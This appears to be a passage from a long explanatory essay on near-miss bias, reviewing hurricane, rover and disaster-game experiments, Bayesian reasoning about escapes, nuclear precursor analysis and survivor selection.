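Tinsley and colleagues used three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. After a resilient near miss, people underestimated the danger of the next hazard and made riskier decisions, such as taking no precautions against it. A vulnerable near miss counteracted this and encouraged more precautions. The pattern appeared in all three settings and among participants whose knowledge of the hazards varied widely. Like the flood insurance study, the cruise setting helps rule out a sense of duty as the explanation, since nobody has a duty to go on a cruise.

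In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that a near miss seems vulnerable when the account highlights the harm the event could have caused. Suppose one householder reads, "Your house came through the last hurricane without damage." Another reads the same sentence with the addition, "but the wind tore the roof off the house next door." The second householder can picture a disaster more easily, but has also learned that the wind on this street was strong enough to remove a roof. A careful estimate of the danger should include that fact.

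Some of the extra caution may therefore be ordinary learning. Dillon says that an account of the possible harm "adds information". In a stricter test of wording, both householders would read about the missing roof, and the text would differ only in whether it emphasized the house that survived or the one that did not. The distinction may not matter much to a safety manager, since either kind of change could be useful. It matters more for the theory, because people who respond to new facts are not necessarily responding to how they are presented.

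### More careful than people who heard nothing?

A vulnerable near miss makes people more careful than a resilient one does, but this may be only because the resilient one reassures them. To test whether a vulnerable near miss itself makes people more careful, researchers need a third group that hears of no near miss.

Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared descriptions of a near miss using a hurricane threat. Participants learned of an earlier near miss that had done no harm, learned of one with prominent negative details, or received no information about a near miss. Those who knew of the harmless one were less likely to protect themselves than people in either of the other groups. The harmless version therefore made people less careful, but the result does not show that the alarming version made them more careful than they would have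 been with no information.

In a column for industrial hygienists, who protect workers from hazards, risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) interpreted the research as showing that resilient near misses substantially reduce the precautions people take. Vulnerable ones don't reduce precautions, he wrote, but "they don't help either." People who hear about a vulnerable near miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about none.

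Sandman thinks that near-miss reports are likely to backfire when they are circulated to persuade staff to be more careful. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of a site's 100 workers would clip on a safety harness if they had heard of no near misses. On his reading, a report that workers find reassuring might lower that number to 45, while one that they take as a warning would leave it at about 60. He still considers near misses a crucial tool for finding and fixing faults, which does not depend on frightening anyone.

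Sandman makes an exception for very vivid near misses. His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, one of the first crises he worked on. The public saw it as nuclear technology going badly wrong. People in the industry pointed out that very little radiation had escaped and nobody had died, and took it as evidence of how safe nuclear power was. Sandman suspects that most safety professionals would call it a near miss. The case fits the experiments reasonably well, because the heavy damage to the plant provided the negative detail that the harmless hurricane lacked. But it is one man's recollection of a controversy in which people also had other reasons to trust or distrust nuclear power.

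Sandman also calls the research "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. That overstates the evidence, because the researchers in these experiments chose which description each person read. The results indicate how people respond to each description, but not how often they hear each one from a supervisor or a newspaper.

Another reason for caution is that much of the evidence comes from one research group. Dillon and Tinsley worked on both of these studies, as well as the rover, insurance and evacuation studies. The hurricanes were also hypothetical. Participants read a few lines about an earlier storm and then made a choice, with little else to think about. A real householder may also be influenced by neighbors, television forecasts or a frightened child, any of which could matter more than how someone described the last storm.

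### Odds, damage or mood

Risk depends on how likely an event is and how bad it would be. As with the rover, Dillon doubts that near misses change how likely people think an event is. She thinks the memory of a near miss may instead change how bad they expect it to be.

Suppose a hurricane has a 30% chance of hitting a street, and leaving would cost a family the equivalent of $1,500 in money and trouble. If the family cares only about the average cost, it should leave when it expects a direct hit to do more than $5,000 of harm, because 0.30 × $5,000 = $1,500. Even if two families both accept the 30% chance, one that remembers an undamaged house might imagine $3,000 of harm and stay, while its neighbors, who remember the roof coming off next door, might imagine $20,000 and leave.

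Dillon suggests giving people who have had a resilient near miss information about the harm that could occur, as well as the official figures. For example, describing what a direct hit does to a house like theirs might persuade a family to leave instead of staying.

In their 2015 study, Dillon and Tinsley considered two aspects of people's general outlook that might explain why the descriptions had different effects. Risk propensity, a person's general willingness to take risks, was stable whatever participants had read, so it couldn't explain the difference. General optimism did vary with the description. People who read about an escape without obvious signs of damage felt more optimistic and took less protective action.

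Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the description changes how optimistic people are, which in turn changes what they do. The evidence for the second step is weaker because the researchers varied what people read, not how optimistic they were. For example, reading about an undamaged house might have caused relief, which might have both raised optimism and made people less inclined to protect themselves. The evidence about perceived risk in the rover experiment has the same weakness.

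It is also slightly odd that a short account of a storm should change someone's *general* optimism, which most people consider fairly stable. The measure may have picked up a passing mood. If so, the effect could fade within hours, and a householder who heard in spring about the last hurricane might be no more optimistic than anyone else when the next one arrived in autumn.

The optimism finding doesn't fit neatly with Dillon's view that people's estimates of likelihood stay the same. Optimists usually expect things to turn out well, which is close to thinking that harm is unlikely. The two accounts are compatible if people feel vaguely hopeful without revising those estimates, but not if optimistic participants privately thought that the storm would probably miss them.

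In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley tried to offset the influence of near misses with messages about the hazard's risk. The theory suggests which messages are worth trying. If people misjudge the odds, stating the odds clearly should help. If they accept the odds but can't imagine the damage, the message needs to describe the damage. If they are simply in a hopeful mood, neither message may work very well, and it might be better to delay the decision or have somebody else check it.

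### Thinking in detail or in general

Samuel Kirshner offers another explanation, which does involve likelihood. A base rate is how often something happens across all similar cases, such as the share of spacecraft that fail when nobody has investigated a design flaw. People neglect base rates when they give too much weight to the details of the case at hand. After a near miss, the most striking detail is that this spacecraft survived.

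Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, reasoned that people would make this mistake more often when thinking concretely. According to construal level theory, people can think of the same thing concretely, focusing on its particulars, or abstractly, focusing on its general meaning. Someone thinking concretely about a hurricane might picture the water stopping at the garden gate, while someone thinking abstractly might see it as one of many storms, some of which flood houses.

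Kirshner ran four studies:

- In the first, people who tended to think more abstractly gave lower ratings to a project manager responsible for a near miss.
- In the second, Kirshner prompted people to think either concretely or abstractly. Those thinking concretely rated the manager higher.
- The third moved to personal decisions about natural disasters, and found evidence that neglect of base rates explained the effect.
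- The fourth varied how distant in time the near miss was, and found that this also affected decisions.

The second study is more informative than the first, because people who habitually think in abstract terms may differ in other ways, such as education. Kirshner's work is also useful because it comes from outside Dillon and Tinsley's group. If it is right, a manager reviewing a near miss could ask how often such flaws cause failures before looking at how this case ended.

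But a large study found limited evidence for construal level theory, which predicts that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, in space or socially. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* reports four preregistered tests of the theory, carried out by many laboratories. The researchers called the results a critical challenge to the theory. In the test of social distance, the effect was at first the opposite of what the theory predicts. After the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options, the effect was practically zero (0.006 standard deviations).

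This weakens Kirshner's fourth study the most, because it relied on distance in time. The second study prompted people directly to think in one way or the other, so its result could hold even if distance has no effect on how people think.

Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking concretely increases the perceived likelihood of risks*, found that people judged risks to be more likely when they thought about them concretely. This seems to contradict Kirshner's finding, but both make sense if concrete thinking gives more weight to whatever details people have in mind. Thinking in detail about a flood would make a flood more believable, while thinking in detail about a house that stayed dry would make people expect it to stay dry again. If so, vivid detail in a near-miss report helps only when it describes the harm that nearly happened, and a vivid account of the escape could make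 readers less careful.

### Readers who bring their own interpretation

Outside an experiment, people usually have to decide for themselves what a near miss means. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, therefore measured what leads people to see an event as resilient or vulnerable. They argue that this interpretation is critical to what people do next. This would help explain why previous research found that experiencing a hazard leads some people to prepare and gives others an unwarranted sense of safety.

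Some people may lean towards one interpretation whatever the event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* introduced a questionnaire, the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, to measure this tendency. The researchers wrote 21 items and tried them on 298 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. To help choose the best 10 items, they used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates where each person stands on a trait and how well each item separates people with more of the trait from people with less. "Polytomous" means that an item has more than two possible answers, such as a range from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

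The researchers compared scores on the new scale with scores on two others, to check that it wasn't just measuring something familiar. One measured risk taking and the other measured locus of control, the extent to which people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. The new scale also predicted how people responded to a near miss in a disaster scenario. That is a fairly easy test, since it uses one set of written answers to predict another. Predicting who boards up their windows after a real hurricane has passed nearby would be much more convincing.

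If the tendency is real, a carefully worded report will still reassure some readers. People also talk to each other, and what they do about a hazard depends partly on what their neighbors do. Dillon asks which interpretation a group would adopt if some members had experienced a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one, and says this needs more research. This is a practical problem for any committee deciding whether to go ahead with a launch.

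Knowledge may matter as well as temperament. Sandman suggests that safety professionals see near misses as warnings because they know roughly how many near misses occur for each accident. If one tank explodes for every 50 near misses, an increase from 10 near misses a year to 40 raises the expected number of explosions from 0.2 a year to 0.8. Workers may not know this ratio. They may take each near miss that ends well as evidence that near misses usually end well, so a supervisor who describes the fortieth as a warning may leave them feeling safer. Sandman says he has not found a study that tests this explanation.

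Sandman's account also helps explain how reassurance can spread from one hazard to another. Every nurse has broken an infection-control rule without anyone falling ill, and may conclude that the rules are "pretty forgiving". That may be roughly true of many infections, but Sandman warned that the same confidence is dangerous with a less forgiving disease. He was writing in October 2014, after two nurses in Dallas had caught Ebola from a patient. Even an alarming description of earlier lapses might not persuade nurses who had seen dozens of them end harmlessly.

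Sandman therefore recommends first convincing people that the behavior causes accidents often enough to worry about, if that is true. He then recommends emphasizing how lucky the escape was and saying less about how well people coped. Otherwise, in his example, a driver who looks at a phone, swerves and recovers may conclude, "I'm a really good driver!"

### One gas leak, two reports

In the comments under Bruce Schneier's blog post *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), a reader described the same computer-security record in two ways. A team asking for money could say that attackers had probed its network 10,000 times "and never breached" it, or that it had detected 10,000 probes and the attackers would find a weakness if they hadn't already. The reader thought the choice was about controlling the level of fear. Another reader, who had been stabbed in the cheek, pointed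 out that a two-inch difference would have meant either losing an eye or having no wound at all, depending on the direction.

Both readers show that much of a description's effect comes from the comparison it makes. A writer can compare what happened with something worse or something better, and can treat a long run of escapes as a sign of strength or as a series of events that could have ended in disaster. The two reports below describe an imaginary gas leak on an oil platform, with the important words in bold.

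> A valve leaked gas onto the deck for six minutes on Tuesday morning. The gas **dispersed safely**, and the crew **brought the leak under control**. There were **no injuries and no damage**. The same valve has leaked twice before this year, and **neither leak caused a fire**.

> A valve leaked gas onto the deck for six minutes on Tuesday morning. **Only a late delivery** had stopped three welders from starting work beside it at nine. **One spark could have ignited the gas and killed them.** The same valve had already leaked twice this year, and **it is still in use**.

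Both reports could be true of the same morning. In the first, "dispersed safely" makes it sound as if gas can be expected to disperse without harm. "Brought the leak under control" rightly credits the crew with stopping the leak, but their work doesn't explain why there was no fire during the six minutes. The last phrase presents two earlier escapes as evidence that the valve is not very dangerous.

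In the second report, the phrase "only a late delivery" identifies what was lucky, and a reader can easily see that the next delivery might be on time. The sentence about the spark describes a specific harm to specific people. The words "still in use" make it clear that the valve's history is a reason to repair it.

The second report is closer to the descriptions that made people more careful in the experiments, but it leaves out that nobody was hurt. Workers who already know this may feel that management is trying to scare them. A fairer version would include it and give the reason in the same sentence: "Nobody was hurt, because a late delivery had kept the welders away." The report should also avoid suggesting that a fire is now "due" after three leaks, which would be the gambler's fallacy. The danger comes from the faulty valve, and it was just as great before the first leak as after the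 third.

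## Is it a mistake to feel safer after a near miss?

Surviving a hazard can be good evidence that the danger is lower than we thought. A householder whose roof has come through five hurricanes has better grounds for trusting it than one whose roof has never been through a storm. In an abstract that Schneier reprinted on his blog, Tinsley and colleagues write that after a resilient near miss people "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of the next hazard. To judge whether a lower estimate is a mistake, we need to know how much the escape should have lowered it.

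Under Bayesian updating, whether it is a mistake to feel safer after a near miss depends on what the person knew beforehand. Someone with plenty of earlier evidence should change their mind less than someone who was guessing.

### Three storms and a 40% risk

The rover's operators read that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Suppose the rover had already driven through three such storms. What they should now believe about the risk depends on where the 40% came from.

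If the engineers know that the risk in each storm is exactly 40%, as a casino knows the odds on a fair roulette wheel, the chance of three safe drives in a row was 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or a little over one in five. The rover was somewhat lucky, and its risk in the fourth storm is still 40%.

Such a figure is usually an estimate. Statisticians often describe an uncertain probability with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* work like counts of past cases. Here *a* stands for storms that wrecked the wheels and *b* for storms that did not. The best estimate of the risk is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and each further storm adds one to *a* or *b*.

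If an engineer's 40% estimate carries the weight of ten past storms, four of them with wheel failure, the prior is Beta(4, 6). Three escapes change it to Beta(4, 9), and the estimate falls to 4/13, about 31%. If another engineer's 40% is little more than a hunch, with the weight of a single storm, the prior is Beta(0.4, 0.6). The same three escapes change it to Beta(0.4, 3.6), and the estimate falls to 0.4/4, or 10%.

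So three escapes can justify no change, a modest change or a large one, and the operators can't tell which from the figure on the screen alone. Kirshner blames risky choices after near misses on base-rate neglect, which can now be defined more exactly as treating a well-founded figure as if it were a hunch.

Sandman, writing for the industrial hygienists' association AIHA, considers it a gambler's fallacy to expect a series of near misses to continue without an accident. That is true of roulette, where the odds are known. But the odds of an accident in a factory are usually unknown, so a long run without harm is some evidence that harm is uncommon. It is a mistake to treat the run as strong evidence when it is short or when the risk was already well understood.

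If we ignored earlier knowledge altogether, three storms without a failure would imply a risk of zero, which is absurd. *Using Bayesian Estimation to Quantify the Risks of Spaceflight* describes the opposite error, in which a simple count overestimates the risk because a disaster comes early in a short record, as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger did.

Learning from an escape has two further conditions. First, the engineers must not have already used the three drives to arrive at 40%, or the operators will count them twice. Second, the next storm must resemble the earlier ones, and the rover must be in similar condition. Its wheels may have worn thin since then. When makers keep replacing a system, as AI developers do with their models, its record may come mostly from earlier versions.

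### How often and how harmful

The rover's operators knew that a storm was coming, but in other cases a near miss is one of the first signs that a danger exists. It then suggests that such events are more common than people thought, because one happened, but also less harmful, because it did no harm.

Suppose a tank at a chemical plant overflows an average of λ times a year, and each overflow has a chance *q* of starting a fire. If learning the value of either number wouldn't change the manager's estimate of the other, the expected number of fires a year is the estimate of λ multiplied by the estimate of *q*.

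The manager is unsure about both λ and *q*. For an uncertain rate such as λ, statisticians often use a gamma distribution, which has a "shape" and a "rate". The shape works like a count of past events, and the rate like the number of years of observation. If the manager's knowledge is equivalent to having seen one overflow in ten years, the shape is 1 and the rate is 10 years, so the estimate of λ is 1/10, or 0.1 a year. Suppose the manager also treats every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is a Beta(1, 1) distribution with an average of 1/2. Expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 fires a year, or one in twenty years.

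In the next year the tank overflows once and nothing catches fire. The shape rises to 2 and the rate to 11 years, so the estimate of λ rises to 2/11, about 0.18. The harmless result turns Beta(1, 1) into Beta(1, 2), so the estimate of *q* falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Multiplying the two gives about 0.061 fires a year, about a fifth more than before, so the manager should be more worried. If the tank had not overflowed, the estimated number of fires a year would have fallen to 1/11 × 1/2, or about 0.045.

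A second plant has had ten overflows in ten years. Its manager knows the frequency fairly well, with a shape of 10 and a rate of 10 years, or one overflow a year. But the plant has just begun to store a new solvent, and nobody knows how easily it ignites, so *q* is again Beta(1, 1). Expected harm starts at 0.5 fires a year. After one harmless overflow in a year, λ is still 11/11 = 1, but *q* falls to 1/3, so expected harm drops to about 0.33 fires a year and the manager is right to feel safer.

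| What happens in the next year | Expected fires a year, frequency poorly known | Expected fires a year, frequency well known |
|---|---|---|
| Before the year begins | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| No overflow | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| One overflow, no fire | 0.061 | 0.33 |
| One overflow, with a fire | 0.121 | 0.67 |

Suppose the estimate of frequency is based on evidence equivalent to *k* past overflows, and the estimate of harm on evidence equivalent to *n*. A new harmless overflow multiplies the first estimate by (*k* + 1)/*k* and the second by *n*/(*n* + 1). Ignoring the small effect of another year passing, the estimated risk rises when *n* is larger than *k* and falls when *n* is smaller. It therefore rose at the first plant, where *k* was 1 and *n* was 2, and fell at the second, where *k* was 10 and *n* was still 2.

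A harmless event should worry people who thought such events unlikely but had some idea of the danger, and reassure people who see them all the time but were unsure of the danger. At both plants, the overflow gives the manager some reason for worry and some for reassurance, and which is stronger depends on what the manager already knew.

The calculation uses only the fact that nothing burned, and an investigation would normally find out more. Suppose welders work beside the first plant's tank on three days in ten, their sparks would certainly ignite the vapor, and the overflow came on one of the other seven days. The manager would learn more about *q* from one conversation with the welders than from several years of counting fires. *q* must be at least 0.3, whatever happened this time, and another overflow on a day without welding should barely lower the manager's estimate.

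### Getting more out of each event

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations learn when they have very little experience, and that advantage of detail over counting is one of its themes. A company may launch only one product of a certain kind, or an air force may lose only one aircraft in a certain way, and statistical methods are of little use with a sample of one. The "or fewer" in the title covers events that nearly happened or that people can only imagine.

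March and colleagues review two strategies for learning from rare events. The first is to examine many aspects of each event and interpret it in more than one way. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) draws on this advice when it recommends treating a unique event as a detailed story instead of a single data point. It adds that airlines have become so safe that those which learn only from accidents will rarely learn anything. The second strategy is to simulate experience, which includes working out what would have happened if a small detail had been different. A near miss suits this strategy because most of the story has already happened.

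Richer stories can mislead. March and colleagues also ask how organizations balance agreeing on an interpretation with getting it right. A committee can settle on a satisfying but false account of why the tank didn't catch fire, and everyone can then act on it. If there were a hundred such events, the later ones would probably expose the error, but after only one, the committee has nothing to check its account against.

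Nuclear engineers have a more disciplined way to work out what might have followed, called precursor analysis. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) defines a precursor as a situation with some but not all of the ingredients of a worse one. Engineers estimate how likely the missing ingredients were. Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh did early work on the statistics of the method, and *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) used simulations to compare several ways of estimating an accident rate from precursors.

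The industry needs such a method because it has had so few accidents. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, count five reactors with serious core damage at commercial power stations, three of them at Fukushima Daiichi, in about 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That averages about one in 3,000 reactor-years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and the average mixes old reactors with much safer new ones.

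The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a precursor program since 1979, when it began shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. A review group had recommended analyzing precursors the year before. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains how the program works. The law requires plants to report failures of safety functions, and the NRC keeps inspectors on site, so compliance is almost complete. Analysts pick out the serious reports and place each on an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. They take what went wrong as given and estimate the chance that everything else needed for core damage would have gone wrong too.

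Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The other generator starts, and the reactor cools normally. If that generator fails to start one time in 50, and the operators would then fail to restore power in time one time in ten, the event had a 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 chance of ending in core damage, which engineers call the conditional core damage probability. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the usual threshold for a precursor at one in a million. Precursors that reach one in a thousand are classed as "significant" and included in reports to Congress, so this imaginary event would qualify even though the reactor was not damaged.

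To estimate an accident rate, analysts add up these probabilities and divide by the reactor-years in which the events occurred. Wheatley and colleagues give the formula as

E[core damage accidents] ≈ Σ *pᵢ*

where E means the expected number, *pᵢ* is the conditional probability for precursor *i*, and Σ means the sum over all the precursors that analysts observed. Say that 200 reactor-years produced four precursors, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.001. The sum is 0.121, and dividing by 200 gives about 0.0006 a year, or one accident in roughly 1,650 reactor-years. A count of accidents over the same period would have given zero.

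The method adds up the probability that each precursor would become an accident, so a lucky escape should count as much as an accident that began in the same way. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1 because the core was damaged, although a crucial valve that stuck open might have closed. They argue that this overcounts the accident. The NRC's choice looks like outcome bias, which the method is meant to avoid.

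Precursor analysis can also show a change in safety that a count of near misses would not show. Sattison reports 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979 and an estimated rate of severe core damage of 2.3 in 1,000 reactor-years. Precursors were no rarer in the next two years, when there were 58, but they were less dangerous on average. The estimated rate fell to 1.6 in 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison warns against reading long-term trends from the program's reports because the methods kept changing, but that matters less for this comparison because analysts used the same selection criteria and much the same process for both periods.

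Initial screening removed 141 of the 165 event reports that nuclear plants filed in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Aviation grades narrow escapes much more roughly. In Bureau of Transportation Statistics figures, a near midair collision is "critical" if chance, rather than a pilot's action, prevented a collision, usually with less than 100 feet between the aircraft. Those cases are near misses in the strict sense and deserve the most weight.

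The weak point of precursor analysis is the probability assigned to each missing ingredient. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis (1998)* notes that a safety system's failure rate in an accident generally differs from its rate in normal conditions. A generator that starts in 49 of 50 monthly tests may do worse in a flood, and the same flood could have cut off the outside power. In that case, the 0.002 in the example is too low.

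The models behind these probabilities are also incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the non-negligible precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. The main thing people learn from such an event is that the danger exists, as when a tank overflows at a plant where nobody had thought it could. That should make them more worried even if the calculated probability is small.

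At Fukushima Daini, a few miles from the Daiichi plant, the 2011 tsunami also caused major flooding. Wheatley and colleagues call the event a true near miss. One of four outside power lines kept working, which let the operators keep control, and they managed the emergency extremely well. An outsider could give the crew most of the credit, but a precursor analyst would also ask how likely the last line was to fail with the other three, and what the same crew could have done without it.

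### The people who did not escape

Stories of narrow escapes are subject to survivor selection. The people or systems that a danger destroyed are missing from the evidence, so what remains makes the danger look smaller than it is.

Two hypothetical harbors each have 1,000 skippers who regularly make a dangerous crossing. One skipper in 100 drowns on each northern crossing, and one in ten on each southern crossing. After five crossings, about 951 northern skippers and 590 southern skippers are alive. Any of them would tell a visitor that all five crossings went fine. The visitor can't judge the danger from their answers, because the skippers who could have answered differently have drowned. Counting the skippers missing from each harbor would be a better way to judge it.

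It would be different if the visitor had chosen one skipper by name before the first crossing, without knowing which of the two routes she would take. If she was equally likely to take either route, finding her alive after five crossings would raise the chance that she took the safer one from 50% to about 62%. Her record is the same as everybody else's, but it counts as evidence here because the visitor would also have found out if she had drowned.

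The rover's operators are in this better position if they have followed it from the start, because they would have recorded its loss. A manager who reviews only the rovers still working, and finds that all of them survived their storms, has learned as little as the visitor in the harbor.

In his column for AIHA, Sandman applies the point to ordinary workplaces, noting that nobody in the current workforce has ever died in an accident. He admits this sounds foolish but thinks it has real psychological effects. A worker with thirty years' experience has survived all thirty, and so has every colleague the worker could ask. In a trade that kills one worker in 1,000 each year, about 97% of people would survive thirty years, so even accurate memories are a poor way to tell that trade from one ten times safer.

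The rules of a reporting system can also introduce selection. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports, mostly from pilots, and excludes accidents. Such a database can show many ways in which flights nearly went wrong, but estimating *q*, the share that did go wrong, requires other data. Analysts partly make up for the missing accidents by searching the database after a crash for near accidents under similar conditions.

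Nor can anyone infer λ from the number of reports. Tamuz explains that this number changes with people's incentives to report, so a doubling may mean twice as many dangerous events or only a more attractive offer of immunity. Some events are never counted, such as a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York that air traffic controllers did not report because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error. Tamuz calls this "defining away" a danger. If a manager used such figures in the tank calculation, the result would look precise but would reflect reporting habits.

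### Could the participants have been reasoning well?

These calculations suggest that participants in the rover experiment could reasonably have lowered the 40% figure after the earlier escapes. They read it without a full account of how reliable it was, so it would have been reasonable to treat it as an estimate.

Such an update could explain even a large difference in behavior. At the stated odds, which included a 95% chance of a storm, driving made sense on average if the gain was more than about 61% of the loss from a wrecked rover. Someone who lowered the 40% to 4/13 would face a 0.95 × 4/13 = 29% chance of losing the wheels, which reduces the required gain to about 41% of the loss. If the gain was between 41% and 61% of the loss, a sensible group would have stayed put without the news of earlier storms but driven on after hearing it. The large gap between the two groups therefore doesn't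 prove an error by itself.

Dillon and Tinsley can reply that people who knew of the earlier storms still put the risk at the original 40%. If the participants meant that answer, they cannot defend their choice by saying the odds had improved. The stakes were also the same for both groups.

Participants may have only copied the 40% from the screen, so a bet would test their beliefs better than a question. Researchers could offer each participant a choice between $10 if the rover's wheels fail in the storm and a lottery ticket with a 40% chance of winning $10. Anyone who thinks the wheels have a 31% chance of failing should take the ticket. If most of the people who drove on took the ticket, they had lowered their estimate of the risk, and researchers would still need to determine whether they had lowered it too far.

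This defense does not apply to the coin experiments by Roberts and colleagues, because the odds of a fair coin are known, like those of the rover with an exact 40%. Lucky guessers still bet more, so some of the reassurance that people take from good luck is a mistake. However, the effect on bets was modest, and the same mistake may not explain all of the much larger gap in the rover experiment.

The case is stronger against the people who judged Chris, the project manager who skipped the investigation of a design flaw. The near miss showed that the flaw, only a possibility before the launch, was real and could disrupt the mission. The harmless ending depended on the position of the sun, which doesn't help predict how the next spacecraft will fare. Anyone planning to fly the same design again should have been more worried after that mission than before it.

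## Does the effect appear with real hazards and real losses?

In the rover, insurance and evacuation studies, participants lost nothing by choosing badly. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 students could lose small amounts of real money in simulated disasters. After a near miss, the students became slightly more likely to move house, the opposite of what we would expect if near misses always reassured people.

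### Blackened houses next door

In each of 400 rounds, every player chose a house on a map of three villages. A house in the safe village earned about 10 points a round. A house in either of the two risky villages earned about 15, but its occupant could lose several hundred points, or roughly 50 to 75 Australian cents, in a disaster. In one risky village, disasters came about once in 100 rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the other, they came about once in ten rounds and hit 9%. In both villages, the chance of damage to any one house was 0.9% a round, and the figures behind that risk stayed on the screen throughout.

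Damaged houses turned black on the map, so players whose houses were spared could see what had happened to their neighbors. The table shows how the percentage of players who moved house changed from the round of the disaster to the next.

| Where the disaster struck | Rare disasters that hit most houses | Frequent disasters that hit a few houses |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own house | +53 points | +45 points |
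| Other houses in the same village | +14 points | +8 points |
| Another village | No increase | No increase |

The black squares resemble the roof torn off next door in the hurricane example, which made that near miss a vulnerable one. The players saw heavy losses at houses with exactly the same risk as their own, whereas the rover's operators read only that the rover had survived. The result therefore fits the research on vulnerable near misses and is evidence only against the idea that every escape makes people bolder.

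Only one house in ten survived when a rare disaster struck, compared with 91 in 100 when a frequent one did, so escaping a rare disaster was very lucky. These escapes had the larger effect, a 14-point rise compared with 8 points for frequent disasters. But they happened much less often in the experiments, and the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point rise runs from 3 to 26, so the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

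The near-miss figures also count moves of every kind, including those that did not reduce risk. Every house in a village had the same risk, so a player who paid the small fee to move within the village was no safer. After a first direct hit, 70% of players moved, but only about 27% went to the safe village. If near misses had a similar effect, many of the players who moved after one faced the same risk in their new house.

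The reaction was also brief. Only 25% of players moved in the second round after a first hit, and only 20% in the third. The 261 players who suffered three or more hits must have gone back to a risky village or never left.

Since players knew the odds, a near miss gave them no new information about the next round. They still became more cautious after one, unlike the lucky coin guessers, who raised their bets. Surprise alone does not explain this reaction, because a disaster in another village was also surprising and had no such effect. However, some players who saw distant disasters were presumably already in the safe village and had no reason to move.

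In two of the seven experiments, players who saw the damage in all the villages chose risky houses more often than players who saw only the damage in their own village, which suggested that information about disasters could encourage risk-taking. The researchers later repeated the comparison with 242 people and did not find the effect.

### Hurricanes that turned away

At the start of September 2019, Hurricane Dorian reached Category 5, the highest category, while it could still have hit Florida. It turned away without making landfall there. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas by telephone during the five days around the storm's approach (*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, 2024). Several months later, 255 of them answered a second survey.

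Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. People's estimates of the yearly chance of a flood and the cost of repairs did not change significantly, nor did their answers about whether a flood was likely enough to concern them. This resembles the rover experiment, where people felt safer but stated the same odds.

But the first survey took place while Dorian was a threat. Suppose average worry is 2.4 in a quiet June, rises to 2.6 when a hurricane approaches and returns to 2.4 in winter. The two surveys would find the same fall that de Wolf and colleagues found, even though nobody ended up calmer than before the storm. The comparison shows that people calmed down once the danger had passed. Near-miss bias would mean that they became calmer than they would have been without Dorian. Testing for that would take a survey from before the storm, preferably with a second group whom Dorian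 never threatened.

The same problem affects a larger change in the survey, a fall in respondents' general aversion to risk from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale. The escape may have made people bolder, but de Wolf and colleagues say it is not surprising for people to be more averse to risk in an emergency.

The fall in worry is also weak evidence statistically. With four measures of flood risk, there is a fair chance that at least one will change by luck. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125, and the p-value for worry was above that, at 0.017. About a quarter of the people in the first survey also did not know that Dorian might affect their area. They hardly had a near miss under Dillon's definition, which requires an expectation of disaster.

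Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina in 1996, and Hurricane Fran did the same later that year. The governor ordered almost identical evacuations, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (1998) reports interviews that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter carried out less than two weeks after Fran with 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach, at the entrances of large stores. Of these residents, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times.

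If these percentages all cover the same people, about 21% stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, while about 3% did the reverse. The people most relevant to near-miss bias are the 58% who stayed for Bertha and came to no harm. On this calculation, more than a third of them left for Fran.

Fran was the stronger storm, which probably explains much of the rise. Without Bertha, perhaps 70% would have left for Fran. But people's own explanations gave little sign of a "crying wolf" effect. About a fifth said they would not leave for another hurricane, and only a few of those mentioned the recent misses. The largest group of them said their home was safe. Some may have come to believe this by sitting out earlier storms, in which case near misses had influenced them without their mentioning it.

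People who evacuated for Bertha also learned what evacuating was like. Hilton Head has only one road off the island, and confusion during the evacuation caused a large traffic jam. Someone who stays home next time may do so to avoid the traffic, even if they think the storm is as dangerous as they would have thought before Bertha.

### Mild events, year after year

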